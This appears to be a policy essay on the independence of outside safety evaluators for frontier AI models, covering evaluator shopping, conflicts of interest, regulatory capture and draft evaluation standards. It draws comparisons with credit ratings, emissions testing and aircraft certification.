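An evaluator that downloads a model mainly has to follow its licence, but one that pays for access to a closed model must also accept the developer's terms of service. OpenAI's terms, for example, have prohibited customers from bypassing its safety measures, and testing those measures involves trying to bypass them. A developer can close an evaluator's account without going to court, and the evaluator may then be unable to finish the test or check whether the developer has fixed a problem.

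Researchers in the United States also worry about lawsuits and prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which bans unauthorised access to computers. In 2022 the Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing researchers or closing their accounts. It also may not cover tests that are not clearly about computer security, such as checking whether a chatbot will help someone make a poison.

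In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find, and not to suspend their accounts. One objection is that criminals could pose as researchers. Longpre and colleagues suggest that trusted outside bodies, such as universities, could vet researchers in advance, or that an independent process could review suspensions afterwards, so that the developer would no longer be the only judge of who may test its model.

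The European Union's Code of Practice includes a narrower protection. Signatories promise not to retaliate against outside evaluators they give access to a model after its release, as long as the evaluators follow certain rules, such as not disrupting the service. This protects an evaluator that publishes an unwelcome result, but only if the developer agreed to give it access.

### Whether rankings have changed low-scoring developers

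Outsiders can also rank whole companies, using public documents where a company doesn't cooperate. The Future of Life Institute, which surveyed eight developers in late 2025, grades them on safety. Meta got an F in December 2024, then a D in both July and December 2025. The ranking may have had little to do with the improvement. Meta published a safety framework in February 2025, but it had promised to do so at the Seoul summit, before the institute published any grades.

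Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose, offers somewhat better evidence. Between October 2023 and May 2024, Amazon's score rose from 12 to 41 and that of AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, rose from 25 to 75. Part of the rise came from a change in method, because the researchers had begun asking companies to submit the information themselves. But companies also disclosed things they had not published before, so being asked by someone who would publish their score seems to have had some effect. The effect did not last at every company. Meta's score fell from 60 in 2024 to 31 in 2025, although the 2025 index also used tougher criteria.

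None of these changes is a clear case of a developer accepting an outside evaluator because of a bad ranking. Company grades may also be harder to act on than crash ratings. Toyota's engineers could see which part of the Camry had failed and strengthen it before the next test. A safety grade of D combines many judgments about a company, and the company's managers can dispute the criteria instead of changing anything.

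## How developers choose and pay their evaluators

A developer that accepts outside evaluation usually chooses the evaluator, and sometimes pays it as well. A developer with ten evaluators to choose from can look for a verdict it likes, instead of having to accept the only evaluator's verdict or go without. Unless the public sees all the results, having more evaluators doesn't give it more information and mostly gives the developer more chances of a favorable verdict.

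### Publishing only the best result

Evaluator shopping can mislead people even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose each evaluator reports a model's true safety score plus a random error. The errors are independent, average zero and have a standard deviation of 1, so about two thirds of reported scores fall within one point of the truth. The developer hires several evaluators and publishes only the highest score.

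The published score is right on average when a developer uses one evaluator. If the developer uses two and publishes the higher score, it overstates the truth by an average of 0.56 points, because the two scores differ by 1.13 points on average and the higher one is half that distance above their midpoint. Adding more evaluators increases both the overstatement and the chance that a model one point below the pass mark will get at least one passing score.

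| Evaluators tried | Average overstatement | Chance that the failing model gets a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 29% |
| 4 | 1.03 | 50% |
| 8 | 1.42 | 75% |

If the developer published all four scores, readers could average them and get an unbiased estimate with a standard deviation of 0.5, half that of a single score. A reader who saw only the best score, but knew it was the best of four, could remove the bias by subtracting 1.03, but the estimate would have a standard deviation of about 0.7.

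Readers of a safety evaluation usually don't know how many evaluators the developer considered. Investors had the same problem with credit rating agencies, which grade the risk that a borrower will not repay. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) quotes a former president of Moody's, who acknowledged in 2008 that "there is a lot of rating shopping". He added that the market did not know which agencies had seen a deal without being hired to rate it.

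The overstatement is proportional to the size of the errors. With a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1, the best of four scores would be only about 0.1 too high. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) use this to explain the timing of ratings inflation. Bond issuers have paid for their own ratings since the 1970s, yet for a long time agencies raised ratings more often than they lowered them, which suggests the original ratings were not inflated. Skreta and Veldkamp argue that shopping for ratings became worthwhile once investments grew complex, because honest agencies rate a simple bond nearly the same but can easily disagree about a bundle of thousands of mortgages.

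Like bundles of mortgages, AI models are hard to rate consistently. Their scores depend heavily on the budget an evaluator allows and which successes it counts. Two competent evaluators could easily reach different conclusions about the same model, and the developer could publish the more favorable one without pressuring either evaluator.

### Choosing a friendly evaluator

Evaluators also differ in how sympathetic they are to the companies they assess. In *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*, Lerner and Tirole (2006) study how the owner of a technology chooses between such certifiers. In their model, the certifier may ask for changes before deciding whether to endorse the technology, and buyers then decide whether to adopt it. A tougher certifier is less likely to endorse the technology, but its endorsement persuades more buyers.

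A developer's best choice of evaluator depends on what customers already believe. Suppose customers will use an AI model if they think it is more likely to be safe than unsafe. A strict evaluator approves only safe models, while a friendly one approves every safe model and half of the unsafe ones. Customers know how each evaluator works, but neither they nor the developer knows whether a particular model is safe.

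| | 20 of 100 similar models are safe | 40 of 100 similar models are safe |
|---|---|---|
| Strict evaluator approves | 20, all safe | 40, all safe |
| Friendly evaluator approves | 60, of which 20 are safe | 70, of which 40 are safe |
| Customers accept the friendly approval? | No, because 33% are safe | Yes, because 57% are safe |
| Developer chooses | Strict | Friendly |

A developer with a poor reputation needs the strict evaluator, because nobody would believe the friendly one. A developer with a better reputation can use the friendly evaluator and raise its chance of approval from 40 to 70 percent. Lerner and Tirole likewise find that owners of more attractive technologies choose friendlier certifiers and make fewer concessions to users.

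In *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, Chiao, Lerner and Tirole found that organisations that favoured technology owners demanded fewer concessions from them, and that better technical standards tended to go to these organisations. So a developer may pick a lenient evaluator because its customers need little persuading that its model is safe, and the choice does not necessarily mean the model is unusually dangerous.

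Lerner and Tirole conclude that regulation can't improve on the owner's choice when a technology is mildly attractive. This is less reassuring for AI safety, because buyers in their economic model weigh the benefits and drawbacks to themselves. In the example, customers accept a group of 70 approved models, 30 of which are unsafe. If an unsafe model mainly endangers strangers, they might want the strict evaluator, but neither the developer nor the customer has to consult them.

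The example also assumes that customers can tell the evaluators apart. If they mistake the friendly evaluator for the strict one, the developer with the poor reputation will choose the friendly evaluator too.

### When an evaluator wants the sale

An evaluator that earns fees has its own reason to be lenient. Bolton and colleagues include this in their model of credit ratings, which has five steps:

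1. A rating agency announces its fee.
2. It studies an investment and forms an opinion, which is more likely to be right than wrong.
3. It tells the issuer what rating it proposes to give.
4. The issuer pays the fee and publishes the rating, or refuses and pays nothing.
5. Investors decide whether to buy. Sophisticated investors allow for the agency's conflict of interest, while trusting investors take the rating at face value.

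The rating agency gets paid only if the issuer likes the rating, but its reputation suffers if an investment it rated highly defaults. Suppose the fee is 10 and the damage to its reputation would be 50. If an inflated rating has a 10 percent chance of ending in default, the expected damage is 5, which is less than the fee, so the agency gains by inflating. At 30 percent the expected damage rises to 15, and the agency is better off being honest. Bolton and colleagues therefore expect more inflation during booms, when defaults are rarer and more investors trust ratings.

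In the model in "The Credit Ratings Game", a single rating agency often serves investors better than two competing ones. When there are two, the issuer can buy only the favourable rating and show it to trusting investors, although both ratings together would give them more information. In a related model by Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, an issuer may start with the strictest certifier if nobody will find out about a failure. An approval from a lenient evaluator may therefore follow a rejection by a strict one.

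Large customers make the conflict of interest worse. In one sample of deals based on risky mortgages, 12 companies arranged 80 percent of the business, so a rating agency that annoyed one of them could lose a lot of work. Bolton and colleagues cite research that found agencies rated large issuers of complex investments more favourably. The market for evaluating the most advanced AI models has even fewer customers, and a company that relied on fees from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind could hardly afford to lose one.

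Bolton and colleagues suggest three remedies that work best together. The first is to make issuers pay before they see the rating, so the agency gains nothing by inflating it. An issuer could still pay several agencies and hide the bad ratings, so the rules must also require publication of every rating. An agency that gets paid regardless of its rating may then stop working hard on its methods, so somebody has to oversee those too.

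### What competition did to credit ratings and emissions tests

For decades, Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated credit rating, and critics called for more competition. A third agency, Fitch, grew from about a tenth of the market for corporate bond ratings in the late 1990s to around a third a decade later. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (2011), Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn compared industries where Fitch had gained more of the market with industries where it had gained less. Where Fitch was stronger, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings matched bond prices less closely and predicted defaults less accurately.

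However, Fitch did not enter industries at random. In 2015, Kee-Hong Bae and colleagues tried to account for unmeasured differences between industries that might affect both Fitch's market share and the ratings, and found no relation between the two. Fitch's growth is therefore only suggestive evidence that competition lowered standards.

Car emissions tests show how customers respond to an unwelcome result. In many American states, drivers have to get their cars tested but can choose the garage. Victor Bennett and colleagues studied 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages for *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013). Garages with more local competitors passed cars at considerably higher rates. They were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed.

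Limits on test prices probably added to the pressure to be lenient, because garages that can't compete on price have to attract drivers in some other way. This study is also correlational, since nobody assigned competitors to garages at random. But it measured customers leaving after a bad result, which is what makes leniency profitable.

The incentives in AI safety evaluation resemble those in vehicle emissions testing. A driver wants a pass, the garage wants the driver to come back, and the people who breathe the exhaust have no say in which garage does the test. A developer that wants to launch a model is in much the same position as the driver.

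### The experiment in Gujarat

The strongest evidence that the choice of auditor matters comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. The state required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm, which the plant chose and paid. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a different system over two years in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They divided 473 plants at random into two groups of nearly equal size. One group kept the existing system, and the other group's audits changed in four ways:

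- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent technicians went back to some plants and measured the pollution again.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the existing system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust). Technicians took their own measurements and found that 59 percent did. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

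Under the new system, plants no longer chose and paid their auditors, and somebody might check the auditors' work. Auditors under this system were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they too reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

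The plants' average emissions also fell by about a fifth of a standard deviation, mainly because the worst polluters cut back. Gujarat's pollution regulator received the audits and could shut a plant down, so plant owners had reason to fear an accurate report. AI developers have much less to fear from an evaluator's report where no regulator can act on it.

Because the researchers introduced the changes together, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Random assignment might have achieved little if nobody had re-checked the readings, because an auditor with a guaranteed fee could have made up the numbers without leaving the office.

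### How rival forest labels affected each other

Competition between forest certifiers had better results in some respects. Environmental groups, timber companies and others founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) in 1993 to certify well-managed forests. The American forest industry's trade association soon started its own programme, the Sustainable Forestry Initiative. In 1999, European forest owners launched another rival, now called the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification. A forest owner who found the FSC's rules too expensive could get a label that was easier to earn.

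At first the American industry programme relied on companies to report on themselves. Environmental groups kept publicly comparing it with the FSC, and large retailers such as Home Depot came under pressure to prefer FSC wood. The industry programme later added outside audits and gave people from outside the industry more say in running it. Christine Overdevest argues in *Comparing forest certification schemes* (2010) that such public comparisons pushed the industry-backed schemes to raise their standards.

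The FSC also loosened some of its rules. At first it allowed its label only on products made entirely of certified wood, but it later let companies mix in other wood within limits. This made the label more practical for paper and timber companies, which had trouble finding enough certified wood, but the label then guaranteed less. Meanwhile, the industry-backed schemes came to cover more forest than the FSC did.

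The weaker scheme improved because campaigners read both sets of rules, explained the difference to the public and could embarrass a big retailer. Nobody put similar pressure on drivers choosing an emissions test. Few people compare AI evaluators as closely as those campaigners compared the two schemes, and the most important differences between evaluators may be in contracts that outsiders can't read.

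### Who pays AI evaluators

METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by not accepting payment for evaluating models or assessing companies' risks. But companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and free tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Losing a developer's tokens would raise METR's costs, and losing access would stop some of its work.

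Free tokens are probably a smaller problem than a fee. METR can't pay salaries with them, and it raises its money from donors. In Bolton and colleagues' terms, METR receives no fee that depends on a favourable result. But a developer can still choose another evaluator, and it can restrict what METR publishes, as Anthropic did in November.

Friendships can also compromise an evaluator. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that many METR staff could not assess Anthropic if they had to meet the legal standards for financial auditors, who generally can't audit people they have lived with or dated. METR deserves credit for disclosing the ties, but disclosure doesn't make it easier for staff to publish findings that could hurt a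 friend's company.

Evaluators are also closely connected with one another. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds that many of the twelve organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum grew with money from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that funds much of the work on AI safety. It also notes that a METR board member had been a founding adviser at Transluce, and that the head of Guidelight, another Forum member, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics.

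Evaluators with the same donors and training are more likely to make the same mistakes than to be lenient. Donors who fear an AI catastrophe might even prefer an alarming report to a reassuring one. Suppose that in the earlier example half of the variance in each evaluator's error came from mistakes they all shared. The best of four scores would overstate the truth by 0.73 instead of 1.03, because a developer can't benefit from a shared error by choosing among the evaluators. But averaging the scores wouldn't remove that error, and four agreeing reports would look more convincing than they should.

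### Anthropic and Accenture

Anthropic's choice of Accenture, a large consulting firm, raises the problem of payment more directly. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced the arrangement on September 18, six days after Amodei promised to host outside evaluators. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes attacking models to find weaknesses, testing safeguards, and assessing whether models act as intended. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such evaluation.

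*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay its evaluator directly. The company says the money should come from a pool or from the government, but that neither exists yet. Its candour is welcome, though the company could have reduced the conflict of interest by choosing an evaluator with fewer business ties to it.

Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced that the two companies were setting up a joint business group and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. Accenture now has a consulting practice built around Claude, so it could lose customers if Claude were reported to be unsafe.

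A month after choosing Accenture, Anthropic said that an evaluator should not hold shares in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture's annual revenue is about $70 billion, so it could survive losing Anthropic's money far more easily than a small evaluator could. But a damaging report would matter more to the people who run Accenture's Claude practice than to the company as a whole, and they might object to one.

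There are good reasons to involve a firm like Accenture, which can hire many more people than METR and knows how businesses use AI. Small nonprofits already struggle to meet demand, so excluding every firm with commercial ties would leave some models with less testing. Accenture's findings would be more convincing on questions where METR or SecureBio can check its work than on a serious danger that it alone evaluates.

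### Goodfire's two roles at OpenAI

Goodfire is supposed to assess OpenAI's models while helping OpenAI improve them. If its researchers find a problem and help fix it, they may later have to judge whether their own fix worked.

OpenAI also considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down, according to a report in The Information, a technology news site, that Mowshowitz cites. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence. But its investors could reasonably hope for another offer, which gives Goodfire a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

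### Whether developers are shopping yet

No AI developer is publicly known to have commissioned several evaluations of the same danger and hidden the worse results. Public evidence suggests the opposite, since Anthropic and OpenAI both kept working with METR after it published findings that were awkward for them.

But the absence of a known case is weak evidence that developers aren't shopping for evaluators, because hidden shopping would look much the same to outsiders as no shopping. Google DeepMind and xAI have used testers they did not name, and evaluators often work under confidentiality agreements. Brundage and colleagues say that public information rarely shows whether somebody softened or withheld a negative finding.

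The shortage of evaluators probably limits developers' ability to shop for a lenient one for now. Only a few organisations can test a model for deception or sabotage, and the best known have more requests than they can handle, so they don't need to please any one developer to stay busy. The shortage may ease as consulting firms enter the market, especially if laws require large developers to hire an evaluator every year. Developers would then have more evaluators to choose from, and evaluators would earn steady fees, the conditions under which emissions tests became lenient.

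A developer can also seek a favorable evaluation without changing evaluators, for example by choosing the training run it is most confident about for the evaluator to study. OpenAI selects the run that METR will examine, but it chose its largest reinforcement learning run so far, which is not an easy case.

Outsiders could see some signs that a developer was shopping for lenient evaluators. The developer might replace an evaluator soon after a critical report, or the evaluators it invites might repeatedly find fewer problems than uninvited ones testing the same released model. Neither sign would prove shopping, because an evaluator might leave for other reasons, and invited and uninvited evaluators have different access to the model. But a pattern across several launches would be hard to explain innocently.

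### What random assignment and pooled funding would need

In September 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposed a system similar to Gujarat's. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, oversee their work, and assign them to developers that opted in. Those developers would pay fees into a common fund.

Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. METR's study of research speed at Anthropic took a little over half a person-year. If six companies each had four assessments of that size a year, the work would take about 13 person-years. At an assumed $500,000 per person-year, it would cost around $6.5 million, excluding computing power. Anthropic's planned investment of at least $1 billion over five years averages at least $200 million a year, about thirty times as much.

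The fund would need a rule for what each developer pays and a way to collect the money. Under the proposal, payment would be optional, so a developer that wanted a friendly evaluator could stay out. The system would then assign evaluators only to the developers least likely to look for a friendly one. Governments could prevent this by making membership compulsory, or by buying AI services only from members.

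Random assignment also works only if evaluators can replace one another. In Gujarat many firms could measure smoke from a chimney, but an expert on viruses can't take over an assessment of scheming. A clearinghouse would have to draw at random from a separate list for each danger, and some lists might contain only one or two names. It would also have to exclude evaluators with a conflict of interest, such as a consulting firm that sells a competitor's models. If a developer could reject evaluators without giving a reason, it could still shop for one it preferred by rejecting the others.

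If a clearinghouse assigned evaluators, developers would have to trust an evaluator they did not choose with secrets worth billions of dollars. Financial auditors see confidential information too, but a company can usually pick its auditor. The clearinghouse would probably need common security rules and penalties for leaks before developers agreed to this.

Re-checking an evaluation is harder for AI than for pollution. Technicians in Gujarat could return to the same chimney and repeat a measurement, but an AI developer may replace a model within weeks. To allow a re-check, the developer would have to preserve the tested version, and a second team would have to repeat some of the tests, perhaps with more time and computing power. Brundage and colleagues recommend that companies, donors, investors and insurers fund public reviews of audit quality, and this funding could pay for some of that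 work.

They also suggest standard contract terms that make it harder to shop around for an auditor, mandatory disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods before people move between AI companies and their auditors. These measures would help even if developers still chose their own evaluators.

The credit rating industry shows how hard it can be to take the choice away from the companies being assessed. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a board assign rating agencies to complex investments. The final law instead had the Securities and Exchange Commission study the idea first. The commission never put such a system in place, so issuers still choose and pay their rating agencies.

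AI developers could solve part of the problem by letting evaluators list every study they start, without waiting for a clearinghouse. Readers would then know whether a published result was the only one or the best of four.

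## Who writes the rules for evaluation

Independent evaluation needs rules on access, redactions and conflicts of interest. It also needs a rule that evaluators must list every study they start, which would make it harder to shop for favourable results. Developers, evaluators and academics all published draft rules in 2025 and 2026, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic began planning a body to set standards for the industry. Companies that help write the rules can shape them in their own favour, even without bribery.

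### How capture works without bribery

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that regulation often serves the industry it covers, because a few companies with a lot at stake organise more easily than millions of people who each have a little at stake. Suppose a rule would cost five developers $20 million each and be worth $2 each to 100 million people. The public would gain twice as much as the developers would lose. But each developer would be willing to pay lawyers to fight the rule, while hardly anyone would spend time defending a $2 benefit.

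AI developers have other advantages that can shape the rules without anyone lying or taking a bribe. For example, an official deciding how long before launch evaluators should get a model would have to ask the developers, because only they know how their launches work. They might truthfully say that six weeks would be disruptive. The official would struggle to find an independent expert to check this, because most people who understand the newest models work for a developer, used to, or hope to. The developers might also suggest that the rule cover finished models, which would leave out the ones they use internally. Evaluators could object, but they depend on access that the developers can withdraw. The official could end up requiring two weeks of tests on finished models.

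It is hard to tell this apart from ordinary influence, since six weeks might really be too long. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), a book edited by the Harvard professors Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, sets a demanding test. Anyone who alleges capture should:

1. say what the public interest required, specifically enough that others could show the claim to be wrong;
2. show that the rules or decisions moved away from it and towards the industry's interest;
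3. show that the industry intended this, and did enough to have plausibly caused much of the change.

Carpenter and Moss distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than no regulation would, from weak capture, which makes regulation less useful but still worth having. The Center for Democracy and Technology describes something like strong capture when it warns that a badly built assessment system could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

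Requiring intent can exclude what the law professor James Kwak, in a chapter of the same book, calls "cultural capture", in which regulators adopt the views of people they identify with, look up to or know socially. An evaluator who goes easy on friends would let the public down even if no company had planned it.

Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 policy experts about regulatory capture in American AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen described agenda-setting, where companies influence which problems officials take up. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten influence over academics, nine control of information, and seven the high status of people in the industry. The experts worried most that this influence would lead to weak regulation or none. Interviews like these can identify likely routes of influence, but they can't show that it changed a particular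 rule.

Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society, and funding it independently of the companies. Governments have made a start. AISI reported that the international network of government institutes finished its first best-practice guidance for outside evaluators in 2026. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the results of a workshop on who should count as qualified and independent.

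### Four sets of rules compared

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, described its members' practices in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). OpenAI published four areas for assessment and seven principles in September 2026, which Constantin summarised. The AI Evaluator Forum, the evaluators' association, issued its AEF-1 standard in December 2025 and added five conditions for embedded evaluation in an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Transluce founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance*. Brundage and colleagues proposed rules for audits to go with their assurance levels.

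| | Independence | Access | Publication | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | "Independence of judgment" | At the times and depths likely to give useful results | No prescribed rule | Dangerous capabilities and safeguards; leaves out broader auditing |
| OpenAI | Assessors reach their own conclusions | Enough to challenge OpenAI's assumptions; partial inside knowledge for testing safeguards | Developer gets time to fix problems and may request redactions | Includes safety cases for training, internal use and release, and safeguards |
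| AI Evaluator Forum | No control by the developer, no other significant business with it, no reward that depends on findings | Same as senior staff who do similar risk assessments | Findings and evidence, after time-limited redaction for listed reasons | Models, serious incidents and company practices |
| Brundage and colleagues | Disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts, waiting periods between jobs | Model internals, training, computing power, records and staff, depending on the assurance level | Public summary or redacted report; full report to the board and sometimes regulators | The whole company, including security and social harms such as addiction to AI |

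The Frontier Model Forum leaves the most discretion to developers. It says that confirmation (checking the developer's own tests) may be enough for a model far from any dangerous threshold. But developers' internal teams assess how close a model is to a threshold, so a developer that underestimated the danger could also get the lightest outside check. The forum says its document describes current practice and doesn't prescribe standards, so the document isn't evidence of regulatory capture. It could become a means of capture if lawmakers copied it because nothing else was available.

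OpenAI's rules cover more, including whether training rewards deception. OpenAI has to state the assumptions and limits of each claim in a safety case, which makes the claim easier to disprove. But OpenAI still writes the claims, so it may leave out some dangers.

The evaluators' letter sets the strictest standard, and several current arrangements fall short of it. It rules out evaluators that have other significant business with the developer, but on the day it came out, Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture, the largest user of its programming tool. Under the letter, evaluators would also have direct contact with the company's board, protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that continues after an unflattering report. OpenAI's embedded evaluators get less access than its senior staff. Anthropic's redactions in November might well qualify as protecting intellectual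 property, but under the letter the redaction process should have a time limit, and Anthropic has announced no date for releasing the evidence.

Brundage and colleagues would accept their lowest assurance level as a baseline for most developers of advanced models, but want the leading companies to reach the second level soon. They also propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. A nonprofit would write the standards and could revoke an auditor's accreditation, but the government would have the final say on the standards, so neither developers nor evaluators could approve their own rules.

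### Gaps in the evaluators' standard

Evaluators have interests too. They want access, money and freedom to publish, and many move between jobs at nonprofits and AI companies. A standard they write themselves may be strict about developers but lax about evaluators' careers.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds AEF-1's check for conflicts of interest weak. The checklist question is whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the developer or a direct competitor. An evaluator who is considering a job offer from the developer, or who left it the month before, can truthfully answer no. Scientific journals usually ask about the recent past as well. *PNAS*, for example, treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

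The checklists in METR's reports can miss ties between evaluators and the developers they assess. One person who worked on METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the checklist answer on simultaneous employment was still no. METR disclosed the talks, which the checklist didn't require, and Bak-Coleman learned of them from that disclosure. A researcher who had recently left OpenAI worked on METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, and the report's checklist doesn't mention the researcher's previous job.

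AEF-1 also bars the developer from controlling the evaluator, but does not expressly bar a competitor from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire, and AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it. American heart associations are stricter when they write medical guidelines. They let an expert with ties to a competing manufacturer join the discussion, but not vote on the recommendations those ties affect.

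These gaps would be easy to close with a question about the last four years and a rule that people discussing a job with a developer may not evaluate it. It is harder to stop evaluators from worrying whether the developer will invite them back, and Bak-Coleman thinks AEF-1 cannot deal with that.

### The companies' plan for a standards body

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led standards body for advanced AI on July 14, 2026, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing the idea before Amodei's September essay. On September 15, OpenAI confirmed the work, according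 to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

As of late September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hoped to launch a "Standards Authority for Frontier AI" by early 2027, without government oversight. It would set standards for testing before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. Stan (2026) wrote in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that its enforcement powers were still undecided.

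The developers would therefore help decide who is qualified to audit them. However, they had first asked for a body with federal oversight, which is evidence that they did not set out to avoid it. That plan stalled when a draft executive order got too little support in the Trump administration. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised the president against a standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first, according to 李 in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*.

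The body would also have to define a "frontier" model. 李 writes that Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to be in the first round of assessments, though the standards could apply to them later. Some people in the industry feared that the rules would become a barrier to smaller competitors. If compliance cost $50 million a year, it would barely affect Google but might force a startup to close, so strict rules can benefit the largest companies, just as weak rules can.

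The organisers' list of possible science advisers included METR's Beth Barnes, although they had not approached everyone on their lists. An adviser with her experience would probably improve the standards. But if she took the post and kept her job at METR, she would be advising a body set up by companies that METR evaluates.

### What FINRA's record suggests

FINRA has much more authority behind it than the planned AI body. Firms that sell securities to the public generally have to join, and FINRA can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, approves most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties.

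Even so, it has missed large frauds. Allen Stanford sold investors about $7 billion of certificates of deposit from his bank in Antigua before the scheme collapsed in 2009. A review for FINRA's board that year found that at least five credible sources had warned its predecessor about the certificates between 2003 and 2005. Staff were slow to investigate, partly because they doubted that the certificates were securities and therefore within their authority. An AI standards body could make the same mistake with a dangerous model that didn't fit its definition of "frontier".

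FINRA publishes brokers' disciplinary records, which lets outsiders check how well the system works. Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru used these records in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019) and found that 7 percent of advisers had a record of misconduct. About half of those caught lost their jobs, but 44 percent of those who lost their jobs found new ones in the industry within a year. Past offenders were about five times as likely as the average adviser to offend again. These are poor results for FINRA, but nobody could have calculated them without its database. An AI body could similarly publish incidents and failed audits.

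### How Boeing came to approve its own aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an airliner's design before the plane can carry passengers. It has long delegated part of this work to manufacturers' engineers because it can't employ enough specialists. In 2019 its acting head estimated that doing all the work in-house would take about 10,000 more staff and another $1.8 billion. Flying became much safer during the decades of delegation, so the practice was not obviously reckless.

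Until 2009, the FAA appointed individual Boeing engineers to act for it, and they reported to the FAA. After that, Boeing chose the engineers, and they reported to Boeing managers. Their unit grew to about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that supervised it had around 40. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the engineers who replied said they perceived undue pressure.

During these years Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, whose larger engines changed how the plane handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically by moving part of the tail. At first MCAS could move it by only 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and let MCAS act at lower speeds, based on a single sensor's reading. The FAA staff responsible for pilot training didn't know about this change when they agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. By November 2016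 the FAA had delegated 79 of the plane's 91 certification plans to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and the crashes killed 346 people. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more crashes over its lifetime. The agency still let the plane fly while Boeing worked on a fix.

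The case meets much of Carpenter and Moss's test. The public interest was clear, since the law required the FAA to make sure the plane was safe. Investigators for the House transportation committee found that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists at Boeing's request, which is evidence for the second and third steps. The failure over MCAS had more to do with deception. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement that two of its pilots had misled the FAA about the software. A company can deceive an honest regulator too, but the FAA had handed Boeing much of the work that might have exposed the problem.

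A 2020 law made the FAA approve the employees Boeing picks to certify its planes on the agency's behalf, and restricted when the FAA could delegate the review of critical new features. METR's staff at Anthropic are better placed than Boeing's engineers were, because Anthropic doesn't employ them. But six people can't follow every change at a company with thousands of employees, and a late change like the one to MCAS could make an earlier evaluation misleading. The FAA could also ground the 737 MAX, and eventually did, but METR can't stop Anthropic from using a model.

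### The dispute over METR's independence

In his essay, Amodei named METR as an example of the evaluators he had in mind, and critics soon attacked it as too close to Anthropic. The capture test supports some of their charges much more than others.

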